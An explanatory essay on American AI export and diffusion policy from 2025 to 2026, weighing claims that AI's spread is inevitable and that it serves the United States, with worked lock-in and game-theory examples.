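# Is the spread of AI inevitable, and does it serve the United States?

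## What AI diffusion means and how it became American policy

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into wide use, within a country or between countries. In American debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the word has also become shorthand for the question of how widely the United States should share the chips, data centres and software in which its companies lead, and with whom. In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, the Commerce Department published a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, and since July of that year American policy has been to support the deployment of American AI around the world.

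Many American officials and technology executives defend the present course with two claims. The first is that the spread of AI is inevitable. The broadest version of this claim is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society must adapt to it. A narrower version is that American restrictions can at most delay countries that want AI and can get it elsewhere. The second claim is that the spread of AI serves the United States, particularly by strengthening it against China, provided that others adopt American AI. Neither claim implies the other. The spread of AI might be unstoppable and still weaken the United States, for example if its rivals gain more. It is also possible that the United States would benefit from speeding up the spread of AI even if governments could slow it down.

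### Four things called diffusion

In its plainest sense, AI diffusion means adoption within a country, as companies, schools, hospitals and public offices begin to use AI in their ordinary work. President Donald Trump used the idea this way in a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), in which he took credit for "accelerating responsible AI adoption." Adoption at home matters most to people who regard AI as a general-purpose technology, which changes how most sectors of an economy work, as electricity did. They think a country gains more from using AI well in many industries than from being first to invent it.

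Export is the spread of AI from one country to others. An American firm may sell chips to a foreign buyer, build and run a data centre abroad, or let foreign customers use its model over the internet.

Armed forces and intelligence agencies also adopt AI for their own purposes, and they can do so without any exports. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 covers this kind of adoption. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), commanders and agency heads remain accountable under the memorandum for ensuring that their use of AI respects civil liberties and the Constitution.

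The fourth kind is leakage, in which a rival gets the technology against the wishes of the government or company that controls it. Smugglers can move chips across borders, spies can copy a model, and front companies can rent computing time. *Trump’s AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), reported ample evidence that Chinese firms had used shell companies to reach leading American chips through cloud providers in Southeast Asia. Export and leakage are hard to separate, since a chip or data centre abroad is easier to get at than one at home. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, noted that Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and stole sensitive information. Such an operation would be easier against a data centre on Saudi soil.

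People can easily mistake evidence about one kind of diffusion for evidence about another. Heavy use of AI in American offices does not show that an Indonesian ministry will buy American cloud services, and a sale of chips to that ministry does not show that its officials do anything useful with them.

### The AI stack

The "AI stack" is the industry's term for the layers a user needs to have working AI. Chips are at the bottom. Training and running AI takes enormous numbers of calculations, which specialised processors, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), carry out in parallel. The computing power they provide is called compute. In mid-2025 the Council on Foreign Relations judged that the design of advanced chips was the only main ingredient of AI in which the United States held a monopoly, through companies such as Nvidia and AMD.

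Data centres and cloud services form the next layer above the chips. A data centre houses, powers and cools thousands of chips, and a cloud company rents out their compute over the internet. Customers can therefore use chips that never enter their own country. A further rule addressed this remote use in November 2026.

The third layer consists of models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust by training it on data until it performs well. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Using a trained model to answer questions and carry out tasks is called inference. Winter-Levy noted that inference may need fewer cutting-edge chips than training does, so a supplier with less advanced chips might still compete in the inference market.

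The top layer is applications, the products that programmers, teachers, doctors and farmers use. A country can buy different layers from different sellers. It can run a Chinese model on American chips, or build its own applications on a foreign model, so there is often no single answer to whose AI it has adopted.

Whether a model's weights are closed or open also matters a good deal for policy. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access, so it can watch for misuse, raise the price or cut a customer off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and modify them, and nobody can recall the copies. Open-weight models therefore spread more easily, and their developers and those developers' governments have much less influence over what users do with them.

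### Three strategies

Winter-Levy's December 2024 study, written between Trump's election and inauguration, followed three months of interviews with companies, academics and officials in the United States, the Gulf and India. Winter-Levy sorts American opinion on AI exports into three strategies and calls them "crude, stylized groupings", but they remain the most useful summary of the debate.

A strategy of control keeps the most advanced AI within the United States and a few close allies. These would include Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which hold key places in the supply chain. India, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) would be excluded. The main instrument is export controls, legal restrictions on sending a technology abroad or giving access to it there, which would apply to chips, large clusters of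 compute and the weights of frontier models. The strategy appeals most to national security officials and analysts who expect dramatic advances within a few years. If AI is about to decide the balance of power, even a short lead is very valuable, and a data centre in a half-friendly state is a risk because the host government could seize it or steal from it. Some supporters also worry that exports would bring more countries into the race and worsen race dynamics, the pressure on rivals to move faster and take less care because the others might win. The strategy depends on the United States and its allies continuing to dominate the supply of advanced chips. Winter-Levy thought they did so for the time being but that their dominance was unlikely to last.

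A diffusion strategy aims to spread American AI abroad as fast and as widely as possible. Winter-Levy writes that its supporters consider attempts to lock up AI within a small club "counterproductive and futile", because they think the spread cannot be stopped and that trying to stop it would hurt the United States. They expect the gain to come largely from lock-in, where users stay with a technology because switching is not worth it. Whoever equips a country first may keep it as a customer for years. Technology companies and venture capitalists back this strategy, as do analysts who expect AI to take decades to spread through economies. They favour open models, and almost all of them oppose export controls on software, though some accept limited controls on hardware.

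A strategy of leverage grants access to American AI in return for concessions. In the narrow version, the concessions concern AI itself. A country that wanted American chips might have to protect model weights against theft, report AI incidents and check who rents its data centres. In the wide version, the concessions can be almost anything, including trade terms, military bases and votes at the United Nations. The American government had already used this kind of leverage. According to CFR, it made the Emirati company G42 give up its Chinese hardware before Microsoft invested in the company in 2024. Negotiators have to judge how badly the other side wants the technology, because asking too much may send the customer to China, while asking too little gives away a strategic technology for too little in return. Bargaining also takes time.

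A person may support controls on one layer of the stack, such as chips, and oppose them on another, such as models. American governments have also mixed the strategies.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

Before 2025, the first Trump administration and then the Biden administration had tightened restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China in steps. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, covered the whole world. It was issued in January 2025 by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls.

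The law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains that the bureau required a licence to export advanced chips to any destination, then created exceptions. How much a country could buy depended on its group. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, that were exempt from the restrictions. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could get no chips. Everyone else fell into a middle tier with caps on the quantity of chips. Digital Policy Alert puts this tier at about 120 countries and CFR at some 150. By either count it covered most of the world, including India, Israel, Mexico, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Several of these governments considered themselves close partners of the United States, and the Gulf states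 in particular were furious.

The bureau also placed a first-of-its-kind control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The control did not cover open-weight models. Data centres could qualify for special authorisation to receive chips if their operators posed no security concern.

Despite the restrictions, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the rule's aim as "secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI". American AI would still spread, but at a pace and on terms that Washington set. This is closest to a strategy of leverage over the middle tier and control over adversaries. Winter-Levy had seen the Biden administration moving in that direction a month earlier.

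The caps never took effect because the Trump administration abandoned the rule days before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025. The bureau told its enforcement officers not to apply it, promised to rescind it formally and said a replacement would follow, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Controls on China remained. That May, Trump also toured the Middle East and announced deals allowing Saudi Arabia and the UAE to import very large numbers of advanced American chips, potentially more than a million.

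David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, gave the reasoning at a conference in Washington that June, the trade publication MeriTalk reported. Sacks complained that diffusion had been "a dirty word" under Biden, whereas for a technology company it is how to win. He still wanted to keep advanced chips from adversaries, but he set a target for everyone else: if American technology made up, say, 80 percent of global compute in five years, "that means that we won". This is a claim about American advantage, not about whether AI's spread is inevitable. It also measures success only by compute, which is one layer of the AI stack. When Sacks spoke of American technology becoming "the standard", he meant market share, not a technical standard, which is an agreed specification or test that products must meet to work together or be accepted.

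### From the AI Action Plan to "super intelligence"

In July 2025 the administration turned this outlook into a programme, America's AI Action Plan, which listed nearly a hundred federal actions under three aims, two of them mainly domestic. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) lists the aims as accelerating American innovation, building AI infrastructure at home, and leading in international diplomacy and security.

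The central document on export is Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which Trump signed on 23 July 2025. In it, he declared that the United States must lead in developing AI and must also ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". The order is meant to strengthen relationships with allies, maintain American technological dominance, and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. It set up the American AI Exports Program, which supports companies that offer foreign buyers a "full-stack" package. The package must contain every layer described above, along with data-preparation systems and security measures.

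The order does not contain the word "diffusion" or any claim that the spread of AI is unstoppable. It offers exporters federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance, which would have little purpose if foreign buyers were bound to choose American AI anyway. Every package must also comply with American export controls, so the order promotes diffusion within limits set by an earlier strategy of control.

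On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage (*President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Researchers usually reserve the new term for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field, but the order sets no such threshold. Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name?* that it borrows the existing legal definition of AI and so covers exactly the same systems as before. Agencies must use the new term in letters, websites and reports, while statutes and existing contracts stay as they are. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose legislation on a definition.

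The order did not change who may buy American AI. On the same day, the administration presented a voluntary accord with leading AI companies, and Vice President JD Vance praised working with such companies rather than regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Trump said its job is to coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect the interests of Americans (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal...*,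 2026). Leading the world in a technology and spreading it abroad are different goals, and Trump's announcement did not specify how the task force should weigh them if they conflict. Trump sounded a little warier on 4 December, when he said that "super intelligence" was a more accurate name than "AI" but that the technology "might be too super" at times and needed some care. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still calling it AI.

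## The case that spreading American AI strengthens the United States

Supporters of spreading American AI abroad usually measure success by market share. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, as saying "the metric is market share." David Sacks wanted American technology to make up 80 percent of global compute. If Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips, had 80 percent of the market in five years, "that means we lost," CIO Dive quoted him as saying.

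It is less clear what to count when measuring market share. Sacks spoke of compute, while Krishnan suggested counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, although outsiders can hardly measure how many tokens Chinese systems process. The choice matters because a user who runs a Chinese model on American chips adds to the American share of compute but to the Chinese share of tokens.

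According to MeriTalk, Sacks warned that losing the AI race would hurt the American economy, affect the military and shift the world's balance of power against the United States.

### The argument in seven premises

Officials and executives tend to make parts of the argument on different occasions. Assembled, it has seven premises:

1. China can supply AI to countries that the United States does not supply.
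2. Sales abroad pay for the research and construction that keep American companies ahead.
3. AI products become more useful as more people use them and build on them.
4. Switching is costly, so customers tend to stay with whoever equipped them first.
5. Countries that depend on American AI are more open to American influence.
6. AI models carry the values of the country that built them.
7. Every American sale takes revenue from Huawei and other Chinese companies, and this includes sales in China.

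Supporters conclude that the United States should spread its AI while keeping its best technology from adversaries. Not all of them accept every premise, and they disagree most about selling to China.

The argument does not require the spread of AI to be inevitable. Premise 1 comes closest to that claim, but it is only about who would fill a gap that the United States left. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, made one of the fullest versions of the case in *Winning the AI race*, his testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. He said that diffusion takes time, investment, partnerships and sound policy. He also argued for wide adoption at home, which is separate from the argument about exports.

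### How sales abroad could build a lead

Smith described a flywheel in which sales pay for progress. Companies build data centres, developers use them to train and run models, and other companies build applications on the models. Customers pay for the applications, and the growing market attracts investment in more data centres. Foreign customers make the market larger. Microsoft was spending more than $80 billion on this infrastructure that fiscal year, over half of it in the United States, and was building in more than forty countries.

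The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, cites the semiconductor industry as evidence in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*. It reports that in 2024 the United States accounted for about 19 percent of world demand for semiconductors, while American companies held about half of the world market and made roughly three quarters of their sales abroad. The industry could not pay for nearly as much research if it sold only at home. But these figures cover all semiconductors, and home demand for AI chips is unusually strong. The institute puts the 2026 spending commitments of the five largest American builders of AI infrastructure at $660 billion to $690 billion. Foreign sales would add to that, but American AI companies depend on them less than the semiconductor figures suggest.

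Nvidia is a better example of the premise about developers. Programmers use Nvidia's CUDA software to run AI calculations on its chips, and PyTorch, the most popular library for building AI models, is built on top of CUDA. Each new program written with these tools gives the next buyer a reason to choose an Nvidia chip. PyTorch is open source, so anyone may use and change its code, yet it still draws users towards a proprietary product. The institute wants American companies to repeat this at every layer of the AI stack.

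Customers also find it hard to change suppliers. A hospital that does so may have to move its data, rewrite its applications and retrain its staff. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in *America’s AI Exports Program* that cloud services retain customers better than hardware sales alone, because the customer keeps getting value from several layers at once. A customer that bought only chips can switch to another brand when they wear out.

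Smith reasoned that because of network effects, in which a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, whoever moved first and fastest would probably win the race for influence abroad. His main precedent was telecoms equipment. American and European companies, including Lucent, Ericsson and Nokia, built the early products and defined the international standards. Huawei then invested heavily, the Chinese government subsidised its sales, and its equipment became the backbone of many countries' networks. By 2020 the first Trump administration was struggling with the security implications. Smith saw early signs of a repeat in AI, with China offering developing countries subsidised access to scarce chips and promising to build data centres for them.

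This history supports part of his case, since it shows that China can win markets with subsidies and that a country's choice of supplier can trouble Washington years later. But it is poor evidence that first movers win, because Western companies moved first in telecoms and lost much of the market to a later, cheaper rival.

### Arthur's model of lock-in

In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur published the best-known model of lock-in, in which a technology can take a whole market because of a small early lead, even when many users would have preferred a rival.

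Suppose two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time and choose once. Half the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. A user who prefers A gets a benefit of 10 from choosing A or 6 from choosing B, plus 1 for every existing user of the chosen technology. For those who prefer B, the 10 and 6 are swapped.

If A has 3 users and B has 6, a newcomer who prefers A gets a benefit of 13 from A and 12 from B, and so chooses A. If B has 8 users, the same newcomer gets 13 from A and 14 from B, and so chooses B. Once B leads by more than 4 users, every newcomer chooses B and its lead keeps growing. The same happens in reverse if A gets more than 4 users ahead.

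Until one side reaches a lead of 5, chance decides who is ahead. With these numbers, it takes 25 users on average for the market to lock in. A head start changes the odds a great deal:

| A's lead at the start | A's chance of winning if half of users prefer A | A's chance if only 40 percent prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 users | 50% | 12% |
| 2 users | 70% | 28% |
| 4 users | 90% | 66% |

In the bottom right-hand case, A takes the market about two times in three even though most people prefer B. A few early sales, perhaps made with government help, can therefore be worth more than many later ones, which is the reasoning behind the hurry to export. The same logic would favour China wherever Chinese companies arrive first. The America First Policy Institute worries about Transsion, Africa's largest smartphone company, which built Chinese models into its phones by default in 2025.

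How well Arthur's model fits AI depends on whether its assumptions hold. If users did not benefit from others making the same choice, those who preferred A would keep choosing A and the market would stay divided. Users in Arthur's model also choose only once, whereas a company that rents access to an AI model by the month can reconsider every month. If its engineers can switch AI models without much work, the size of the user base will matter little. Arthur's model fits CUDA much better because programmers have spent years writing code for it. Lock-in may therefore be strong for chips but weak for AI models.

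### Influence, values and trust

Dependence can give a supplier power over its customers, as the United States has experienced with Chinese rare earths. The America First Policy Institute recounts that on 29 September 2025 the Trump administration extended its export controls to the foreign subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. Ten days later Beijing threatened to control any product, made anywhere, that contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese refining technology. Chipmakers need these minerals, and Washington suspended its rule for a year.

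Supporters of exports want the United States, rather than China, to hold a similar position in AI. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of minerals and other inputs outside China's control. More than 20 countries have joined, including India, Japan, South Korea and the UAE.

Washington hopes to gain influence by supplying AI to other countries. A supplier has influence because it could cut a customer off, but few governments will depend on a supplier that seems likely to do so. Smith told senators that other countries would use American AI only if they could trust it and count on uninterrupted access. He therefore opposed the caps in the AI Diffusion Rule but supported security standards for data centres abroad. He said customers in countries such as Switzerland, India and Indonesia now feared losing access and might turn to alternatives.

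In June 2026 the Trump administration gave buyers a new reason to worry when it told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to deny foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* argued that the order undermined the administration's export strategy and increased demands abroad for "AI sovereignty", a country's control over the AI it relies on. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) noted that other companies might avoid Anthropic's troubles and that joining the federal export program still had advantages. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, but by then foreign governments had seen how quickly it could end.

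The premise about values applies mainly to models. The America First Policy Institute observes that Chinese models often refuse to discuss Tiananmen Square or Taiwanese independence. If students and journalists in a third country rely on such a model, the Chinese government's limits on speech affect what they can learn from it. William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, said in an International Trade Administration statement that the next generation of AI infrastructure should rest on "American technology, standards, and values." But chips do not convey values in this way, so selling a government American chips does not determine what its citizens will read.

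### Selling chips to China

China is an awkward case for the goal of market share. Krishnan defended limited chip sales there, arguing that they take revenue from Huawei and so slow its technical progress. He said the chips on offer were older models, such as Nvidia's H20, and that China would not get enough of them to catch up. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) reported that, for comparison, he cited Elon Musk's plan to deploy a million of Nvidia's far more powerful Blackwell chips.

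Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also argues that if Chinese programmers cannot buy Nvidia chips, they will write their software for Chinese ones, and Chinese companies will then be able to export the chips and software together. The same reasoning underlies CUDA, Nvidia's own software platform, which ties developers to its chips. Nvidia would profit from selling chips to China.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks such sales defeat their own purpose. At the Axios event where Krishnan spoke, Amodei argued that even older American chips can help Chinese developers improve their models, which compete with American ones around the world. A sale could slow Huawei's chip business while speeding up a Chinese model developer, and it helps the United States only if the first effect is larger.

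The Chinese government had meanwhile told its large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. Axios suggested that Chinese officials may have accepted Krishnan's reasoning about Huawei's revenue. If so, that lends his premise some support, but the policy won't work, because the United States cannot draw customers away from Huawei if the Chinese government stops them from buying American chips.

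The Trump administration also weakened its own case by demanding a share of the revenue from chip sales to China, because money that goes to the Treasury does not pay for Nvidia's research. The share was 15 percent under the terms it announced in August 2025. Other supporters of exports would exclude China. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, wants America to export advanced compute, "just not to China".

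### The American AI Exports Program

The program Trump ordered in July 2025 is the main attempt to put the argument into practice. The Commerce Department launched it on 21 October 2025, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, and invited companies to apply between 1 April and 30 June 2026.

Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), companies apply as a consortium that can supply the full-stack package Trump's order requires. An American company must lead each consortium as its "anchor member". At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should normally come from the United States, and Americans should own and control at least 51 percent of the company behind the model. An American company may build its offer on someone else's open-weight model if the model does not come from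 China or another "country of concern". No company from such a country may join a consortium or work for one as a subcontractor.

The Commerce Department can relax the rules on hardware and models for a foreign "National Champion Enterprise". Such a company may supply the largest share of the hardware, or the model, but only in a package for its own country. The exception responds to the demand for AI sovereignty, but it partly undercuts the aim of selling American technology at every layer.

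An approved consortium goes on a menu that American diplomats and trade officials show to foreign buyers. It may also get introductions to foreign governments, faster review of its export licences and referrals to federal lenders. The Commerce Department does not guarantee a licence, a loan or a customer.

The Commerce Department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). On 16 November 2026 it named the first 33 consortia in the program, now called the American SI Exports Program. Nineteen companies lead these consortia, and several lead more than one, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). They include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks, Snowflake and the business software company Salesforce. *Salesforce is among 33 groups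 the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* (Stan, 2026) describes Salesforce's package, which combines its own cloud system and data tools with AI agents that run on its own models and those of other companies.

A second route opened on 30 November for companies pursuing a particular foreign deal. They need to supply only the layers the buyer wants.

### The Gulf deals

The largest commitments so far came from direct bargaining between governments. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia as pairing Gulf money with American technology. CSET thinks the two countries came first because they had money to invest, centralised governments and urgent strategic reasons of their own. Broadband Breakfast reported that, under the UAE pact, regional partners committed to building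 data centres aligned with the United States and buying American chips. Krishnan presented the pact as the administration's strategy in practice.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a deal with Qatar under which it will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 may go to QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The operators must control physical and remote access and check who their customers are, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance. The department values the exports at tens of billions of dollars (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

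Supporters of diffusion say these deals keep Chinese equipment out of a region where China had made inroads, give American companies a large new market, and bring Gulf capital into American-led projects. CSET also sees an opportunity to build American security and transparency rules into foreign infrastructure. But it warns that without effective oversight and continuing American leverage, the results could be "technically American, but strategically unaligned".

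Commerce reduced that risk by reserving two thirds of Qatar's allowance for American operators. It favoured them again in the November rule that formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion, but exempts American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one.

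### Would companies have made these deals anyway?

Sam Winter-Levy, whose three strategies appear above, and Teddy Tawil accept the strategic logic of promoting American AI abroad but object to how the government is doing it. In *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (June 2026), they argue that Commerce has left the main decisions to industry without telling companies which markets matter or what foreign buyers want. Commerce may therefore approve deals that the companies would have pursued anyway. Such deals might still be good for the United States, but the program would not have caused them.

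GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) raises the same doubt, noting that companies along the AI supply chain already seem able to distribute their products worldwide. The program's list of winners gives this doubt some weight, since it includes Microsoft, which was building AI infrastructure in more than 40 countries before the program existed, and Salesforce, which says its technology already supports government work in more than 30.

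Under Commerce's call for proposals, a consortium has a stronger case if it targets a market where American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. But Commerce may approve a package for any foreign market, and applicants for the menu need not name a buyer. If no buyer has been identified, it is hard to tell whether government support changed a decision.

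*America has a plan to win the AI export race*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, supports government export promotion but argues that federal money and diplomacy can improve an offer but cannot replace companies' own work in a market. On this view, it is sensible to leave the choices to industry. Leicht, in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, sees a need for government because many importing countries misjudge what AI they will require. The America First Policy Institute cites research in which each dollar from the Export-Import Bank, a federal lender, caused $4.50 in additional American exports. This is evidence that public finance can produce sales that would not otherwise happen, but it concerns exports in general, and the program does not guarantee anyone a loan. The institute considers the present incentives too weak to draw large AI companies into strategic projects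 and wants the government to reserve about $75 billion for them.

More money would not remove the difficulty. Winter-Levy and Tawil point out that the deals that most need government support are also the most likely to become expensive projects with no sustainable business, and that the countries where China is a serious competitor are the most inclined to buy from both China and the United States. They suggest that officials look for a serious customer in a country that could lean toward either power, and for a use of AI that would be hard to abandon. Commerce can apply that test more easily to the applications it began taking on 30 November, since each concerns a particular deal.

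## The case that the spread of AI cannot be stopped

Supporters of exporting American AI often add that AI will spread whatever governments do. When they call this "inevitable", they may be making any of five claims:

1. People and organisations around the world will use AI widely.
2. Someone will build the most advanced AI systems that are possible.
3. All this will happen at about the present pace.
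4. AI will keep its present form, in which a few companies train large general-purpose models and develop them into agents that can do whole jobs.
5. A particular country, such as the United States, will gain from it.

A person can believe that powerful AI is inevitable without being sure how soon it will arrive or whether America will stay ahead. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei described humanity's passage to powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable", Quartz reported. He wrote that AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years if exponential progress continued, which was "not certain", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He also opposes chip sales to China, which would make little sense if America's lead were assured. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agreed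 about the chips but criticised Amodei for ruling out stronger measures on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless.

### Technological determinism

Merritt Roe Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, traces the modern debate about technological determinism to Karl Marx, who wrote that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and that the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. From the 1960s to the 1980s, writers such as Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner described technology almost as a force with its own will. Ellul thought people do make choices, but under pressure to choose whatever works best.

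Later historians and sociologists studied how people developed particular machines, and found rival designs, dead ends and disagreements about what a machine was for. Even the bicycle could have turned out differently. Smith notes that historians who study the origins of technologies closely generally see them as social products that democracies can control. "Technological determinism" became a term used mainly by people who reject the view it describes.

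Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, thinks these critics dismissed too much. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that scholars who study individual decisions tend to find choice, while those who study centuries tend to find patterns that nobody chose. He compared them to scientists studying water, who can explain ripples by wind and thrown stones but need the Moon to explain the tides. Someone who noticed the Moon's influence before anyone understood gravity would still have been right but, like the determinists, would have lacked a mechanism to explain it.

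### How competition narrows the choice

In 2015 Dafoe proposed a mechanism he called military-economic adaptationism. Every society can at first adopt or ignore a new technology, but sooner or later one uses it in a way that makes it richer or stronger in war. That society can then outcompete its neighbours for resources or threaten them, so they must adopt the technology too or lose resources. In the long run most surviving societies are adopters, because those that held out have either changed or disappeared. Dafoe argues that competition "forces us through" the door that critics of determinism used to say technology merely opens.

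Most societies adapt without waiting for an invasion. Dafoe compares their foresight to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers find a bad wing without crashing an aeroplane. A historian who studies one ministry in peacetime may therefore see only officials with ideas and ambitions, although fear of falling behind has shaped both.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. By his account, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had lost the skill. Japan kept this policy for roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan's new rulers set out to learn everything they could about Western industry.

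This is good evidence that a society will eventually use a technology that gives other societies power over it, but poor evidence of how soon, since two centuries is far longer than any government plans for. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan and that a country on the Asian steppe could not have waited so long. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, which should give countries more freedom to choose, though he thinks fear of losing ground to an adversary still influences governments.

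The example also gives reason to doubt that a country gains by spreading its technology. The United States forced Japan to open, and within 90 years Japan was using modern industry to fight the United States for control of Asia.

The theory applies only to technologies that make their users richer or stronger. If an army adopted an AI system that failed in combat, competition would put that army at a disadvantage.

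### A game with two states

A simple game shows how competition can make adoption predictable even when nobody wants the result. Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide once whether to adopt a powerful military use of AI, without knowing the other's choice. If both abstain, each gets 3. If only one adopts, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both adopt, they pay for an arms race in which neither gets ahead, and each gets 1. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

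| | B abstains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A adopts** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by adopting, whatever B does. If B abstains, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B adopts, A gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both adopt and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It results from the payoffs, which governments can sometimes change.

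Suppose the two states agree to inspections, and a state caught adopting alone loses 2. If the probability of detection is *p*, adopting alone is worth 4 − 2*p* on average, while abstaining together is worth 3. Cheating is therefore worth less than abstaining once *p* is greater than one half. With a 75 percent chance of detection, a cheat can expect only 2.5. A heavier penalty would make up for weaker inspections. If the penalty were 4, *p* would only have to be greater than one quarter.

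Mutual abstention is then stable, but so is mutual adoption, because a state that expects its rival to adopt still does better by adopting. If A thinks B will abstain with probability *q*, abstaining is worth 3*q* to A and adopting is worth (4 − 2*p*)*q* + (1 − *q*). Abstaining is better only if *p* times *q* is greater than one half. With a 75 percent chance of detection, A must be more than two-thirds sure that B will abstain. A government that thinks the spread of AI is unstoppable will put *q* close to zero and adopt, however good the inspections are, so its belief can help cause the spread.

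States that face the same choice every year may not need a penalty to hold back. A state that adopts AI while its rival holds back gains 1 point in the first year, but if the rival then adopts for good, the first state loses 2 points in every later year. Restraint can last if both states value each year at least a third as much as the year before. It breaks down if a one-year head start brings a permanent advantage, as some people expect of advanced AI.

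The payoffs are assumptions, and the result depends on them. If adopting alone were worth less than 3, a state that trusted its rival to abstain would also abstain, even without a treaty. Many civilian uses of AI involve no dilemma. For example, a hospital in Indonesia can adopt AI without making Americans worse off. The game also has just two states, equally strong, that must adopt AI fully or not at all. It leaves out companies, the danger of accidents in a race, and who would impose the penalty.

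Training a frontier model would also be much easier to detect than running a downloaded one in an office, because training requires a large data centre that is hard to hide. An agreement not to build the most advanced systems is therefore more plausible than an agreement not to use AI.

### Would someone build it anyway?

Dafoe's theory explains why societies adopt a technology once it exists. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that advanced AI is bound to exist. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where any barriers people put up only delay its arrival at the bottom.

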